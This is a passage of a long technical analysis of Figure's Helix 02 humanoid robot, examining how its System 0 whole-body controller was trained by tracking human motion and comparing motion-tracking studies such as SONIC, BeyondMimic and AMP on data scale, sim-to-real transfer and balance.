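| Spin kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Walking hardly needed either technique, while the acrobatic movements depended on ending attempts after a fall. The backflip's score of 0.73 is misleading because that policy never learned to turn over in the air and made a small backward hop instead. A policy can therefore get a high tracking score while missing the most important part of a movement.

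Long recordings are a further problem because most of their content is easy. Liao and colleagues worked with clips of about three minutes, divided into one-second segments. They recorded where the policy failed and started more attempts in and just before those segments, but spread a share of attempts equally across all segments. For example, if one of 100 segments accounts for 40% of the failures and the equal share is 10%, about 36% of attempts would start in that segment, and 0.1% would still start in a segment with no failures.

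With this method, policies learned three long clips of dancing and fighting in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training. Policies trained without it still could not complete the clips after 30,000 rounds, failing at moments such as a cartwheel or a spinning jump. The method also halved the number of rounds needed to learn a short goal celebration.

The equal share is there because policies forget movements they have learned. Luo (2025), in *Learning Universal Humanoid Control*, tracked 529 movements that a policy had failed at some point in its training. The policy never learned roughly 30 of them. It learned the rest but later forgot them, and each time it learned new movements it began to fail at others. *ZeroWBC* (2026) also describes a system that favours difficult clips but keeps practising the easy ones, and that introduces new clips gradually. Figure has not said how it divided S0's practice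 among the 1,000 hours of recordings.

### Tracking a movement or imitating a style

A tracking policy needs a reference to follow at every moment, so a person or another program has to choose the clip. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement with an adversarial style reward. A network called a discriminator learned to distinguish recorded movements from the policy's, and the policy earned more reward when its movements were classified as recorded.

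The discriminator gives each tiny piece of movement, from one moment to the next, a score D. It learns to give recorded movements a score of 1 and the policy's movements a score of −1. The reward is:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

A score of 1 gives the full reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. The team added a separate reward for completing a task, such as reaching a place or hitting a target, and weighted the style and task rewards equally.

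If a clip shows a person raising a foot to a door after two seconds, a tracking reward compares the robot's pose at two seconds with that particular pose. A style reward accepts any movement that resembles something in the collection, at any time. A policy trained with both a style reward and a reward for moving the door could learn to use one of the recorded foot movements. A tracking policy doesn't select movements this way, because it follows the targets it receives, which in Helix 02 come from S1.

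A style reward gives the controller more freedom, but it can make training unstable because the discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Peng and colleagues had to add a mathematical penalty to the discriminator to prevent this. Tracking avoids this problem, but people have to design the error measures and decide how to weight them.

### From simulation to a real robot

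A policy that learned to balance in one simulation may depend on details that are wrong for the real robot. Domain randomisation reduces this risk by varying masses, friction, delays and other properties during training, so the policy has to work across a range of values that should include the real robot's.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman varied the friction between the feet and the floor from 0.3 to 1.2. They moved the torso's centre of mass by up to 2.5 cm forwards or backwards and up to 5 cm in other directions, and added errors to the sensor readings. Every one to three seconds, a simulated push changed the robot's speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction. The finished policy ran on a real G1 without further training. The robot kept or recovered its balance when people pushed and dragged it, and it could squat on a soft mattress, although the researchers thought walking on one would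 require special training.

Liao and colleagues argue that too much randomisation makes movement worse. They varied only the friction, the torso's centre of mass and small errors in joint calibration, and added pushes. Their policies performed 29 demanding clips on a real G1, including cartwheels and jumps with a full turn. Figure describes S0's domain randomisation as "extensive" but has not listed what it varied.

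The disturbances used in training also affect what the robot can do with its hands. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained another version of their policy with random forces of up to 20 N on the hands. In simulation, it tracked movements about as well as the original. They then tested each policy once on the real robot, hanging weights from its hand. With 4 kg, the elbow moved 15.5° under the original policy and 6.6° under the new one, which then held 5 and 6 kg. Brief pushes to the body had not prepared the original policy for a steady load. A stack of plates puts a steady load on the hands, and a dishwasher door puts one on the foot, so S0 may have needed similar training for the kitchen task.

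### Figure's path from walking to stunts

Figure trained the walking controller it introduced for Figure 02 in March 2025 with a reward for resembling human walking and several other rewards. It collected years of simulated experience in a few hours, then ran the same network on ten robots without adjusting it for each one. A separate control loop, running about 1,000 times a second, corrected the torques for errors in the simulated model of the motors.

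An experiment in *DeepMimic* shows why a designer might combine these kinds of reward. Peng and colleagues trained a character to hit a target with a spinning kick. It succeeded in 99% of trials when they rewarded both imitation and hitting the target, in 19% when they rewarded only imitation, and in 55% when they rewarded only hitting the target. In a throwing task, the policy trained only to hit the target did best, at 93%, but it ran to the target with the ball. The policy trained with both rewards succeeded in 75% of trials, and the one trained only to imitate succeeded in 5%.

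S0 learned by tracking recordings, without a separate reward for each skill. Engineers can extend such a network by adding recordings, although they still have to set the weights and penalties in the shared reward. The throwing experiment suggests that this kind of training alone would not be enough to complete a task. For example, S0 can raise a foot as commanded, but S1 has to output a movement that brings the foot to the door.

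*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) adopts Figure's term "System 0" for the whole-body controller in any robot with this three-layer design.

Figure again used a narrower kind of training when it retired its Figure 02 fleet. According to Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (30 September 2026), the company wanted to destroy the robots to protect its proprietary hardware. It trained a new model in simulation to make them jump into molten steel, using stunt artists' movements as a reference. The robots practised by jumping from the second floor of a Figure building onto airbags, then made the real jumps at a foundry in Imatra, Finland, which the team had never visited.

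The project shows that Figure could get a real robot to perform a small set of specialised movements in a new place. It provides less evidence about balance, because the robots did not have to land on their feet. Figure did not say why it trained a new model. S0 may have suited only Figure 03's body, or its recordings may have included nothing like a stunt jump. The company also did not report the number of attempts or the success rate.

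### The scale of System 0's training

Figure trained S0 in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. S0 has 10 million parameters, which is large for a tracking policy. The layer sizes that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman list imply well under a million. S0 is still small enough to run quickly. If it uses each parameter once per update, then at 1,000 updates a second it needs about 20 billion additions and multiplications a second, a modest load for a modern processor.

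S0 takes five steps for each set of targets from S1, so it can correct for a shove before the next set arrives. If the shove moves the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 2.5 mm in the 5 milliseconds between sets of targets but only 0.5 mm in the millisecond between S0's commands.

A robot can keep its balance with a slower network than S0. The G1 policy that withstood pushes ran 50 times a second, and the controllers at the joints applied the spring formula between its updates. S0's higher speed may let the network handle some of the control that those simple controllers provide on the G1.

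The amount of practice depends on how fast the simulations run. In real time, 200,000 simulated robots gain about 56 hours of experience every second. At that rate, they would complete 1,000 hours of movement, as much as Figure's whole collection, in about 18 seconds. Training would repeat each recording many times, with different pushes and physical properties.

Figure has not published the speed of its simulations or the length of S0's training. Simulations can run slower than real time when many robots share a processor. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained 8,192 simulated robots on one graphics card for about 25 hours. Their settings imply that each robot had 2 hours 40 minutes of experience, so the simulation ran at about a tenth of real time. Together, the robots had about two and a half years of experience. At the same pace, S0's simulations would produce 6 hours of practice a second,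 rather than the 56 they would produce in real time. Figure could raise that rate by using more graphics cards.

### What replaced the 109,504 lines of code?

The count of 109,504 lines comes from Figure, which has not explained what the code did or compared the old and new controllers on the same task. A network could plausibly take over this work, since Liao and colleagues used the same training settings for everything from balancing on one leg to sprinting.

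Figure's robot almost certainly still runs some conventional software. Liao and colleagues' robot used C++ code to run its policies and communicate with the hardware. A conventional program estimated the motion of its body 500 times a second, and errors in that estimate caused some of the robot's failures. S0 also needs the motion of the robot's base as an input, so something has to measure or estimate it. Training S0 requires more software, including a simulator, a retargeting program and code for the reward, and much of the engineering has moved there from the robot.

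The main drawback is that engineers can't inspect the controller as easily. In ordinary code, they can find the rule for shifting weight before a step, test it separately and change it. S0 has about 91 parameters for every line of code it replaced, and engineers can't read a meaning from any of them. If S0 leans too far when it lifts a foot, the likely remedy is to change the data or the reward and train it again. Luo's results suggest that retraining could damage movements that worked before, so engineers would need to test each new version in full.

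Engineers can at least test a policy in far more situations in simulation than they could arrange in a laboratory. They need many tests because a small risk of falling is easy to miss. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policies had no falls in 1,024 test movements, but the risk could still be as high as about 0.3% per movement. If each of the 61 actions in Figure's kitchen task carried that risk, about one run in six would include a fall. A test with 200,000 movements and no falls would lower the upper limit to about 0.0015%, but only for conditions that the simulator reproduces correctly. The 1,024 movements were made without a load, and they missed a weakness that appeared when a weight made the G1's arm sag.

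Unfamiliar situations are the hardest to test. Liao and colleagues report that robots running policies trained with reinforcement learning often move erratically after a fall or when something blocks them. Hand-written code can also fail in unexpected situations, but engineers can add a rule that stops the motors. They can put similar limits around a network. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, for example, cap the torque at each joint regardless of what their policy outputs. Figure has not said what limits it places on S0.

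## Does more human motion data make a better controller?

Figure has not published an experiment that removes some of S0's motion data and keeps everything else the same. The best evidence comes from other teams that trained controllers by motion tracking and varied the amount of data. In their experiments, more hours of the same kinds of movement helped only a little, while new kinds of movement and more computing power helped more.

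### NVIDIA's SONIC study

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy at NVIDIA to follow a very wide range of movements with a G1 robot. The team started with about 700 hours of motion capture and removed movements that the robot could not perform on an empty floor, such as climbing stairs or sitting on a chair. That left 611 hours in 317,189 clips, including mirrored copies. BONES-SEED is the public part of this collection. The training clips include more combat (50,162) than object handling and tool use together (24,433).

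The main training run used 128 graphics cards (GPUs) for seven days, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. Each card simulated 4,096 robots, so about 524,000 practised at once.

The team then varied three things separately:

- **Data:** from about 22 hours to the whole collection.
- **Network size:** 1.2, 16 or 42 million parameters.
- **Computing power:** about 2,000, 9,000 or 21,000 GPU-hours.

An attempt failed if the height of the robot's pelvis, hands or feet strayed more than 25 cm from the reference. For successful attempts, the researchers also measured the average position error of 14 body parts relative to the pelvis. The hardest test had 7,016 clips of 182 types of movement absent from the training data. The largest network succeeded on 99.6% of them (about 28 failures) with an average error of 23.8 mm, and the smallest on 98.0% (about 140 failures) with an average error of 27.7 mm.

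Success rates rose with more data, larger networks and more computing power, but accuracy hardly depended on the amount of data. Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026), in *QTOP*, calculated from SONIC's results that each doubling of the data reduced the position error by 0.53%, while each doubling of computing power reduced it by 3.1%. At that rate, going from 22 to 556 hours of motion reduces the error by about 2.5%, or 0.6 mm.

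The extra hours may have done so little because of how Luo and colleagues chose the smaller datasets. They sampled evenly across the types of movement, so even 22 hours contained much of the variety of the full collection. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of more examples of each type.

On a real G1, the largest network completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt each. The average error was 25.7 mm, compared with 22.3 mm for the same movements in simulation. The feet were much less accurate, with an error of 53.7 mm on the real robot and 29.0 mm in simulation. An error of 5 cm matters little in a dance, but it could make a foot miss the edge of a dishwasher door.

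### More hours or more variety?

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, tested variety more directly. They combined eight public collections into 567 hours of motion for the G1, more than half the total Figure reports for S0. They then trained policies on five datasets, each containing all the smaller ones.

To measure variety, they sorted samples of the robot's poses and speeds into 2,000 groups and counted how many each dataset reached. The groups came from the largest dataset, so that dataset was bound to reach almost all of them.

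| Training data | Hours | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|
| One third of BONES-SEED | 90 | 93.7% |
| Two thirds of BONES-SEED | 179 | 93.5% |
| All of BONES-SEED except the test clips | 268 | 93.7% |
| The same, with six other collections | 395 | 98.3% |
| The same, with one more collection | 567 | 99.95% |

Tripling the data from 90 to 268 hours without adding variety improved the policies only marginally. Adding the other collections made little difference on unseen BONES-SEED clips but produced large gains on 1,649 recordings from new sources. Those additions increased both the hours and the variety, but since tripling the hours alone had done little, variety is the more likely cause of the gains.

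Zeng and colleagues conclude that a policy trained only on walking is unlikely to perform a cartwheel, and that training it on cartwheels is unlikely to improve its walking.

Computing power may limit a policy before the data does. At Qualcomm, Peschl and colleagues trained an 11.5-million-parameter tracker, close to the size of S0, on 4, 12 and 24 hours of motion. They fitted this formula to the errors:

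error = E₀ + A × D^0.0915 × C^−0.592 + B × D^−0.0277

D is the hours of motion, C is the GPU-hours, and E₀, A and B are constants. The middle term is the error left by too little training, and the last is the error left by too little data. Doubling the GPU-hours cuts the middle term by 34%. Doubling the data cuts the last term by only 1.9% and raises the middle term by 6.5%, because the policy has more movements to learn in the same time.

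The formula predicts that doubling the computing power helps more than doubling the data, up to about 700 GPU-hours. Peschl and colleagues do not claim that the formula holds for much larger collections. They suggest that data may matter more once a policy has enough computing power to learn from it.

The largest collection, used in *Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports a similar view. It has 2 billion frames of motion, much of it estimated from video. That is about 11,000 hours at 50 frames a second, but roughly four fifths of it is copies that the team sped up or slowed down.

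They first trained separate policies on about 300 groups of similar movements, then trained one network to imitate all of those policies. Two of their comparisons change the data but not the network:

| Network | Increase in data | Success on unseen movements | Fall in position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million parameters | 2 million to 20 million frames | 83.3% to 86.0% | 26% |
| 22.1 million parameters | 200 million to 2 billion frames | 88.3% to 90.4% | 7% |

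Both comparisons involve a tenfold increase in data, but the second improved accuracy much less. With the full 2 billion frames, enlarging the network to 80.4 million parameters raised the success rate to 92.6%, a gain about as large as that from the last tenfold increase in data.

Some trackers work with very little data. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a policy trained on one graphics card with about 3.5 hours of selected recordings. The policy followed movements that were not in its training data and ran on a real G1 robot. *EGM* (2025) compares a large collection filtered by software with a small one chosen by hand, and concludes that the quality and diversity of the data are crucial.

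Adding poor recordings can make a collection harder to learn from. In *OmniTrack* (2026), policies trained on ordinary retargeted movements became less stable and less successful as the researchers added more of LAFAN1. This did not happen when they first converted the recordings into movements the robot could physically perform. Figure's 1,000 hours could therefore be more or less useful than 1,000 hours from another source, depending on how the company filtered and retargeted them.

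### How do the general trackers compare?

Before SONIC, GMT (2025) also attempted to make one policy follow many movements. It combined the outputs of several small networks, a design called a mixture of experts. Qi and colleagues put its training data at about 6 million frames, or 33 hours at 50 frames a second.

BeyondMimic, by Liao and colleagues, mainly learned individual motion clips. The team also trained a second policy, a diffusion model, that could combine movements from those clips to reach a waypoint, avoid an obstacle or follow a joystick. A diffusion model produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. An engineer could give the policy a new task by writing a simple cost function, without retraining it.

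Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with a version of BeyondMimic they had retrained to follow many clips, and with Any2Track, another 2025 tracker. One of their tests used PHUMA, a set of 68,326 movements, many of them estimated from video.

| Tracker | Success on new types of movement | Success on PHUMA |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| BeyondMimic, retrained | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Any2Track | 61.6% | 78.5% |

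SONIC had far more data than the other two, which learned from LAFAN1. Its design and retargeting also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its lead came from data. SONIC's score is slightly lower than the 99.6% above because the team used a different simulator for this comparison.

The choice of success measure can change these results dramatically. SONIC tries to match the recorded pose without correcting its position in the room, and its test allows the robot to drift. Zeng and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if any tracked part of the body was more than 50 cm from its intended place in the room. On their recordings from new sources, the results were:

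| Tracker | Success | Position error with drift removed |
|---|---|---|
| GMT | 8.6% | 90 mm |
| SONIC | 59.4% | 43 mm |
| Zeng's tracker, without its position in the room | 25.5% | 39 mm |
| Zeng's tracker, with its position in the room | 97.8% | 40 mm |

The last two rows show the same policy with and without data on the robot's position. It copied the pose about equally well in both cases, but without position data it drifted too far in three quarters of attempts. A low score on this test therefore does not mean that the robot fell. On a real G1, Zeng's team used wearable tracking devices to supply the position.

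Drift matters more when a robot is working in a kitchen than when it is dancing. If the robot ended up 20 cm too far from the dishwasher, S1 would have to correct the targets, because S0 has no camera input.

### Why can a tracker fail outside its data?

SONIC's success with unseen movements appears to conflict with a common criticism of tracking policies, that they are brittle outside the recordings they learned from. Wang, Mungai and colleagues at the RAI Institute (a robotics research organisation) and Carnegie Mellon University make this criticism in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*.

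Luo's team tested the policy on new movements on flat ground, while Wang's team kept the same movement but placed the robot nearer to a box, further away or at an angle. A policy can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

In the second test, a tracking policy called ZEST had learned to walk up to a box and jump onto it by following a single recording. If the robot started too close to the box, the recording was still at the walking stage and its target position was behind the robot. The policy often made the robot jump backwards toward that position and lose its balance.

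Wang and colleagues designed a method that uses the recording only during training. The finished policy receives the state of the robot's body and a target location, and has to work out the movement for itself. It practises two tasks:

1. **Imitation.** The robot starts close to a pose in the recording, and its target is where the recording leads. It earns reward for matching the recorded movement, but the policy does not receive the recording as an input.

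2. **Reaching a goal.** The robot starts in a random state with a random target. It earns reward for approaching the target, facing the right way and arriving, however it moves.

Training starts mostly with imitation, while a simulated force helps hold up the robot's torso. As the robot gets better at matching the recording, the force fades and the robot spends more of its practice reaching goals. The same network learns both tasks, so it can adapt the recorded movements to new starting points.

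The team trained a separate policy for each of three skills, each from a single recording taken from ordinary video. They compared the method with ZEST and with a policy trained only on hand-written task rewards. For jumping and climbing onto the box, the harder test moved the starting point by up to 2 m forwards or backwards and 1 m sideways, and turned the robot by up to 45°. The changes were smaller for climbing down.

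| Skill and starting point | Tracking only (ZEST) | Task rewards only | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump onto box, usual start | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Jump onto box, varied start | 17% | 54% | 62% |
| Climb onto box, usual start | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Climb onto box, varied start | 57% | 53% | 76% |
| Climb down, usual start | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Climb down, varied start | 90% | 91% | 98% |

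These are simulation results. A real G1 led with either leg when climbing and skipped the walk when it started close enough to jump. A motion capture system supplied the robot's position, so it did not have to find the box with cameras.

An ablation tested whether both tasks were necessary. Without practice at reaching goals, success from varied starts fell to 27% for jumping, 53% for climbing up and 70% for climbing down. Without imitation, the policy never succeeded in jumping or climbing onto the box, even from the usual start. The policy in the table that used only task rewards did better because the researchers had written more detailed rewards for it. Training the policy on both tasks in full from the beginning also produced no successful jumps or climbs onto the box, so the gradual shift mattered too.

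The results show that a tracker can be brittle when it follows one fixed recording, but not that a tracker trained on hundreds of hours of data is equally brittle. More data alone would not solve the problem, because the system still has to choose a movement that suits the situation. In Helix 02, S1 has to do this, for example by making the robot step back from the dishwasher before it raises its foot. S0 could still fail if S1 sent it a movement very different from those S0 was trained on.

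### Natural appearance, stability and range

Figure claims that human data gives S0 "stable, natural motion," and its list of skills, from walking to crouching, implies a wide range of movement too. The experiments support stability, naturalness and range to different degrees.

There is good evidence that human motion data makes a robot's movement look more natural, and the effect does not require a large collection. In the RAI Institute's tests, the policy without a recording rushed through tasks in about 2 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds in the recordings. It jumped off a box about 50 cm high instead of climbing down. With a single recording, the combined method learned a controlled descent. A larger collection can provide human examples for more skills, but none of these experiments shows that adding more walking data to an already large collection makes a walk look more human.

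Natural movement is not necessarily stable. When Wang and colleagues varied the starting point for the jump, ZEST kept its joint positions closer to the recording than the combined method did, but succeeded much less often. The policy that used only task rewards moved unnaturally but still succeeded every time from the usual starting point.

The effect of the recordings on stability is harder to separate from that of the rest of the training. SONIC kept a real G1 upright when someone dropped an object weighing about 11 kg onto it from above head height. But its training also included simulated pushes and varied physics, and its success rates improved with computing power as well as data.

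In another test, Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically to walk, without motion tracking. At commanded speeds of up to 5 m/s, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs and OpenHomie in 86. OpenHomie's survival rate fell sharply above about 2 m/s, which is faster than a robot needs to move in a kitchen. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the best version of OpenHomie survived 95% of runs. The two controllers differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of human recordings.

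Close tracking can also cause problems when the robot touches something. *Compliant GMT* (2026) argues that general trackers learn to be stiff, which can make them unsafe when disturbed. A stiff robot keeps pushing towards the recorded pose when a person or piece of furniture is in the way. *Compliant GMT* adds a second network that adjusts the reference motion so that the body yields when pushed.

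The best-supported benefit of larger collections is that controllers can follow a wider range of movements, provided the extra recordings differ from those already in the data. In Zeng's experiments, policies followed movements from new sources much better after the researchers added new collections, but not after they added more of BONES-SEED. SONIC also followed dances, a sword lunge and a roundhouse kick that were absent from its training. It failed at crawling like a zombie and sitting cross-legged, which involve long or complicated contact with the floor.

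### What do these results imply about System 0?

S0 falls within the range of sizes that other teams have tested, although its collection of recordings is unusually large for its network.

| Controller | Hours of motion | Parameters | GPU-hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTOP | 24 | 11.5 million | Up to about 1,300 |
| SONIC | 611 | 42 million | 21,000 |
| Humanoid-GPT | About 11,000, mostly speed-altered copies | 80.4 million | 15,000 |
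| S0 | More than 1,000 | 10 million | Not published |

A network of 10 million parameters is probably large enough for a general tracker. SONIC's smallest version followed 98% of unseen types of movement with about an eighth as many parameters. Zeng's team found that a 3-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, matched or beat a simpler network of 11.9 million, and that making the transformer larger helped less and less.

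The 1,000 hours probably gave S0 a wide range of movement if they were as diverse as Figure says. The total alone is weak evidence of that range, because 1,000 hours of walking and reaching could include fewer kinds of movement than 100 hours of varied activity. The total also doesn't show that S0 is more accurate than SONIC. If the trend in SONIC's results continued, going from 611 to 1,000 hours would reduce the position error by less than half a percent. Figure's choice of recordings and the length of S0's training could easily matter more than the extra hours.

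S0 could plausibly follow a foot lift or hip swing that doesn't exactly match any in its recordings. SONIC performed a kick that was not in its training data, which shows that a tracker can transfer its balance on one leg to a new movement. There is much less evidence about pushing a door or a drawer. Luo's and Qi's teams both removed movements that relied on furniture or stairs. SONIC's reward also included a small penalty for contact with any part of the body other than the wrists and ankles, so it did not practise pushing with a hip.

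## Where did the foot and hip movements come from?

The movements most likely came from a person who demonstrated them, either by operating the robot or by wearing sensors in the same kitchen, though Figure has not confirmed this. Figure's description of Helix 02 makes it very unlikely that the choice to use a hip or a foot came from S0, whatever its 1,000 hours of recordings contained.

Tangermann inferred from the look of the movements that they came from motion capture of people. But training on data from human robot operators or on videos of people could also make a robot move like a person, so the look of the movements is weak evidence for one source over another.

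Figure presents the foot and hip movements as examples of "using the entire body as a tool" but does not say where they came from. It says S0 enabled all the results, which include picking a single pill out of a medicine box with the help of palm cameras and fingertip sensors. Figure doesn't list those cameras or sensors as inputs to S0, so S0 can't have taught the robot to find a pill. By "enabled," Figure probably means that S0 kept the robot upright and moved its joints, while S1 and S2 determined what it did.

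### What information does System 0 receive?

Suppose the robot stands beside a drawer in the same pose twice, once with the drawer open and once with it closed. The joint positions and base motion are the same both times, so S0 cannot distinguish the two situations from the state of the body. The robot can push the open drawer and leave the closed one alone only if S1 sends different targets. S1 has the camera images, so the information that the drawer is open enters through S1 or S2.

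S0 can detect the drawer only after the hip touches it. The drawer's resistance then keeps the joints from reaching their targets and tips the body slightly, and both effects appear in S0's inputs. Figure lists contact among the things S0 handles.

Figure's list of inputs to the S0 network may be incomplete. It includes only joint state and base motion, but S0 must also receive S1's targets to track them. Figure is less likely to have left out a camera, because S0 would have had little use for one in training. Figure describes the training data as joint positions, which do not show whether a drawer is open.

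S1 sets a target for every joint, so the targets that take the hip to the drawer come from S1. S0 can change the lean of the body or the timing of a movement to prevent a fall. If S1's targets had been less complete, with positions only for the hands, for example, S0 could have supplied a hip swing from its recordings.

S2 may have contributed to the choice, since it puts behaviours in order. But Figure's example instructions name tasks and places, such as "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups", not parts of the body, so the hip push more likely came from S1. This division isn't certain, because Figure trained S1 and S2 together in the first Helix and may have done so again.

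### What taught System 1?

Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour from several robots and operators. To label the data, it gave a vision-language model video clips from the robots' cameras and prompted it to write the instruction that would have produced the action in each clip. Each training example paired an instruction, camera images and the robot's state with the action that the operator had made the robot perform.

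Figure trained the network by regression, which adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its output and the recorded action. Figure did not add a separate reward for closing a drawer. A network trained this way can learn to use a hip if operators do so whenever their hands are full, but the training does not encourage the movement if no operator ever makes it.

The first Helix's examples covered only the upper body, so Helix 02 needed examples or practice that included the legs. Figure's launch post gives the hours of data, the network size and the number of simulations for S0, but does not describe S1's training data.

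More information came out in September 2026, when Figure announced Helix 2.5. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 02 could unload a dishwasher but first needed data from the place where it would work. 华尔街见闻 and 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) describe Helix 02 the same way. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the Helix 02 policy in Figure's comparison had learned from data collected in the evaluation environment.

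All four accounts draw on the same announcement, so their agreement is little extra evidence. They also leave open whether operators controlled a robot at the site or people did the chores themselves. Even so, on-site collection suggests that somebody did the dishwasher task, or parts of it, in the kitchen from the video.

Figure's staff have not publicly explained how they recorded whole-body examples. Brett Adcock came closest in an interview about three weeks after the launch. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), he said that training data had to match Helix's observation and action spaces, meaning what the network receives and outputs. A robot under an operator's control can record all of S1's inputs and outputs as it works, while a person filming with a phone records only a rough equivalent of the head camera's view.

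Adcock also said that teleoperation at scale would not be enough and that Figure planned to learn from people instead. That plan was for covering many homes and tasks, so Figure could still have used teleoperation in a single kitchen. He said the same system could already do laundry and other chores if Figure had enough training data for them, which suggests that Helix 02 still needed examples of each kind of task.

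Figure employs people to produce such examples. According to its undated job advert *Humanoid Robot Pilot*, pilots "wear teleoperation equipment and guide the robot through designated behaviors" and upload the results for training. Figure's *Helix Data Creator* (July 2026) describes data creators who wear sensors and follow written movement protocols at regularly changing sites around the Bay Area. That version appeared six months after the kitchen video, but in an older version of *Helix Data Creator*, the job also involved frequent travel to different locations.

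Demonstrating the kitchen task many times would have been cheap. A thousand four-minute runs come to about 67 hours, less than a seventh of the first Helix's data. At the top pay rate for a pilot, wages would be about $2,700, or several times that including failed runs and time to put the dishes back. Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026, according to TBPN Digest.

### Three possible explanations

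An operator may have demonstrated the movements, S1 may have learned them from videos of people, or S0's training may have made them the easiest solution for S1 to find. Each explanation leads to different predictions:

| Explanation | What S1's training records would contain | What the robot would do at the same drawer with empty hands | What it would do in a kitchen without training data |
|---|---|---|---|
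| An operator demonstrated the movements | Hip and foot pushes, with a target for every joint | Perhaps still use its hip, if the operators always had full hands there | Often miss the drawer or fail to try |
| S1 learned from videos of people | People pushing with hips and feet, without a robot | Usually use a hand, as people do | Use its hip in some unfamiliar kitchens |
| S0's training made them the easiest solution | Trial and error, with no examples of the movements | Use whatever earned the most reward in practice | Perhaps try an elbow or a knee |

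The foot and hip movements may have come from **an operator's demonstration**. This would fit Figure's earlier methods, the job adverts, the reports of on-site data and what Figure wrote about later tasks. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the robot tucks a container under one arm to free both hands for picking up toys, and throws a towel over its shoulder. Figure says the system "learns the strategies directly from data". In a bedroom, the robot stands on one leg and presses the pedal of a bin with its other foot. Figure says Helix 02 learned this and the other bedroom skills "just by adding new data", with no change to the core algorithm.

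These strategies are similar to closing a drawer with a hip. Figure needed new data each time, so S0's original recordings were not enough to produce them. The company does not say which layer the new data trained, but the robot has to see where a pedal is to press it, so at least some of the data probably trained S1.

Figure's selection of demonstrations may have favoured the hip push. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that Figure removed slow, missed and failed demonstrations from the training data for a parcel-handling version of the first Helix, but kept those in which the operator corrected a mistake. In the kitchen, an operator who put the dishes down, closed the drawer by hand and picked the dishes up again would have lost several seconds. If Figure used the same filter here, S1 would have learned mostly from the faster runs, in which the robot used its hip.

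This explanation requires equipment that transfers an operator's leg and pelvis movements to the robot while keeping it balanced, and such equipment exists. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes a virtual reality system for controlling the company's Atlas robot in tasks that range from finger movements to whole-body reaching and walking. Atlas keeps its balance with a model predictive controller, which uses a physical model of the robot to repeatedly plan its movement over the next few moments. A robot can therefore perform whole-body demonstrations without a controller like S0.

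If Figure's operators drove the robot through S0, the human motion data affected the demonstrations too. An operator could then record a foot lift only if S0 could keep the robot standing while it lifted its foot. Figure's claim that S0 enabled the results would then be correct, even though an operator chose the movement.

Tangermann could also be partly right. If workers in sensor suits performed the chores and Figure converted their movements into targets for S1, the hip push came from motion capture, but from recordings made for S1 rather than the 1,000 hours that trained S0.

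**Videos of people** are a less likely source. Figure used first-person video in 2025, but only to teach Helix to navigate. To teach a hip push from video, Figure would have had to convert the footage into joint targets for the pelvis and legs, and a camera on a person's head rarely shows their hips. The video might show the drawer closing but not how the person moved to close it.

The largest collection of this kind came too late for Helix 02. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company spent four months building its video pipeline before announcing it. 爱范儿 dates the start of collection to May 2026 and the announcement to 25 August. Before that, Figure had tried to buy data but found that vendors could not meet its standards for quality, diversity and speed. Some of its own or purchased video could still have helped Helix 02 learn when people close drawers, with the movement itself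 learned from demonstrations.

The explanation closest to Tangermann's claim is that **S0's training** caused the movements. S0 makes some movements easier than others because it was trained to follow human motion. If S1 had learned by trial and error, with a reward for closing the drawer without dropping the dishes, it might have learned to use a hip swing because the movement worked well and S0 could perform it reliably. The hip swing would then have appeared without anyone demonstrating it.

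This could only have happened if S1 tried out actions during training, because regression does not search for easier movements. Figure's launch post mentions reinforcement learning only for S0, but the company uses it more widely. Its job advert *Helix AI Engineer, Robot Learning* lists both behaviour cloning (imitating recorded actions) and reinforcement learning among the techniques for its camera-driven policies. An S1 that first copied operators and then improved by trial and error would fit that advert. In that case, practice might have refined a hip push that an operator had introduced.

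The evidence favours demonstration, mainly because Figure had already trained S1 that way and because Helix 02 reportedly needed data from the site. No one outside the company can rule out a mixture of methods.

### How much does a hip push disturb the robot's balance?

When the robot pushes a drawer, the drawer pushes back. This moves the centre of pressure, the average point at which the floor supports the robot, away from the drawer. If that point reaches the edge of the area around the feet, the robot starts to tip.

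Assume that the robot has a mass of 60 kg and pushes with a force of 30 N at a height of 0.8 m. If it moves slowly, the shift is:

shift = (force × height) / (mass × gravity) = (30 × 0.8) / (60 × 9.81) ≈ 0.041 m

That is about 4 cm. If each foot is 10 cm wide and their centres are 20 cm apart, the supported area is 30 cm across, which leaves 15 cm on either side of the middle. The robot then has plenty of room even without compensating, and it could push with about 110 N before it began to tip. With all its weight on one foot, the limit would fall to about 37 N.

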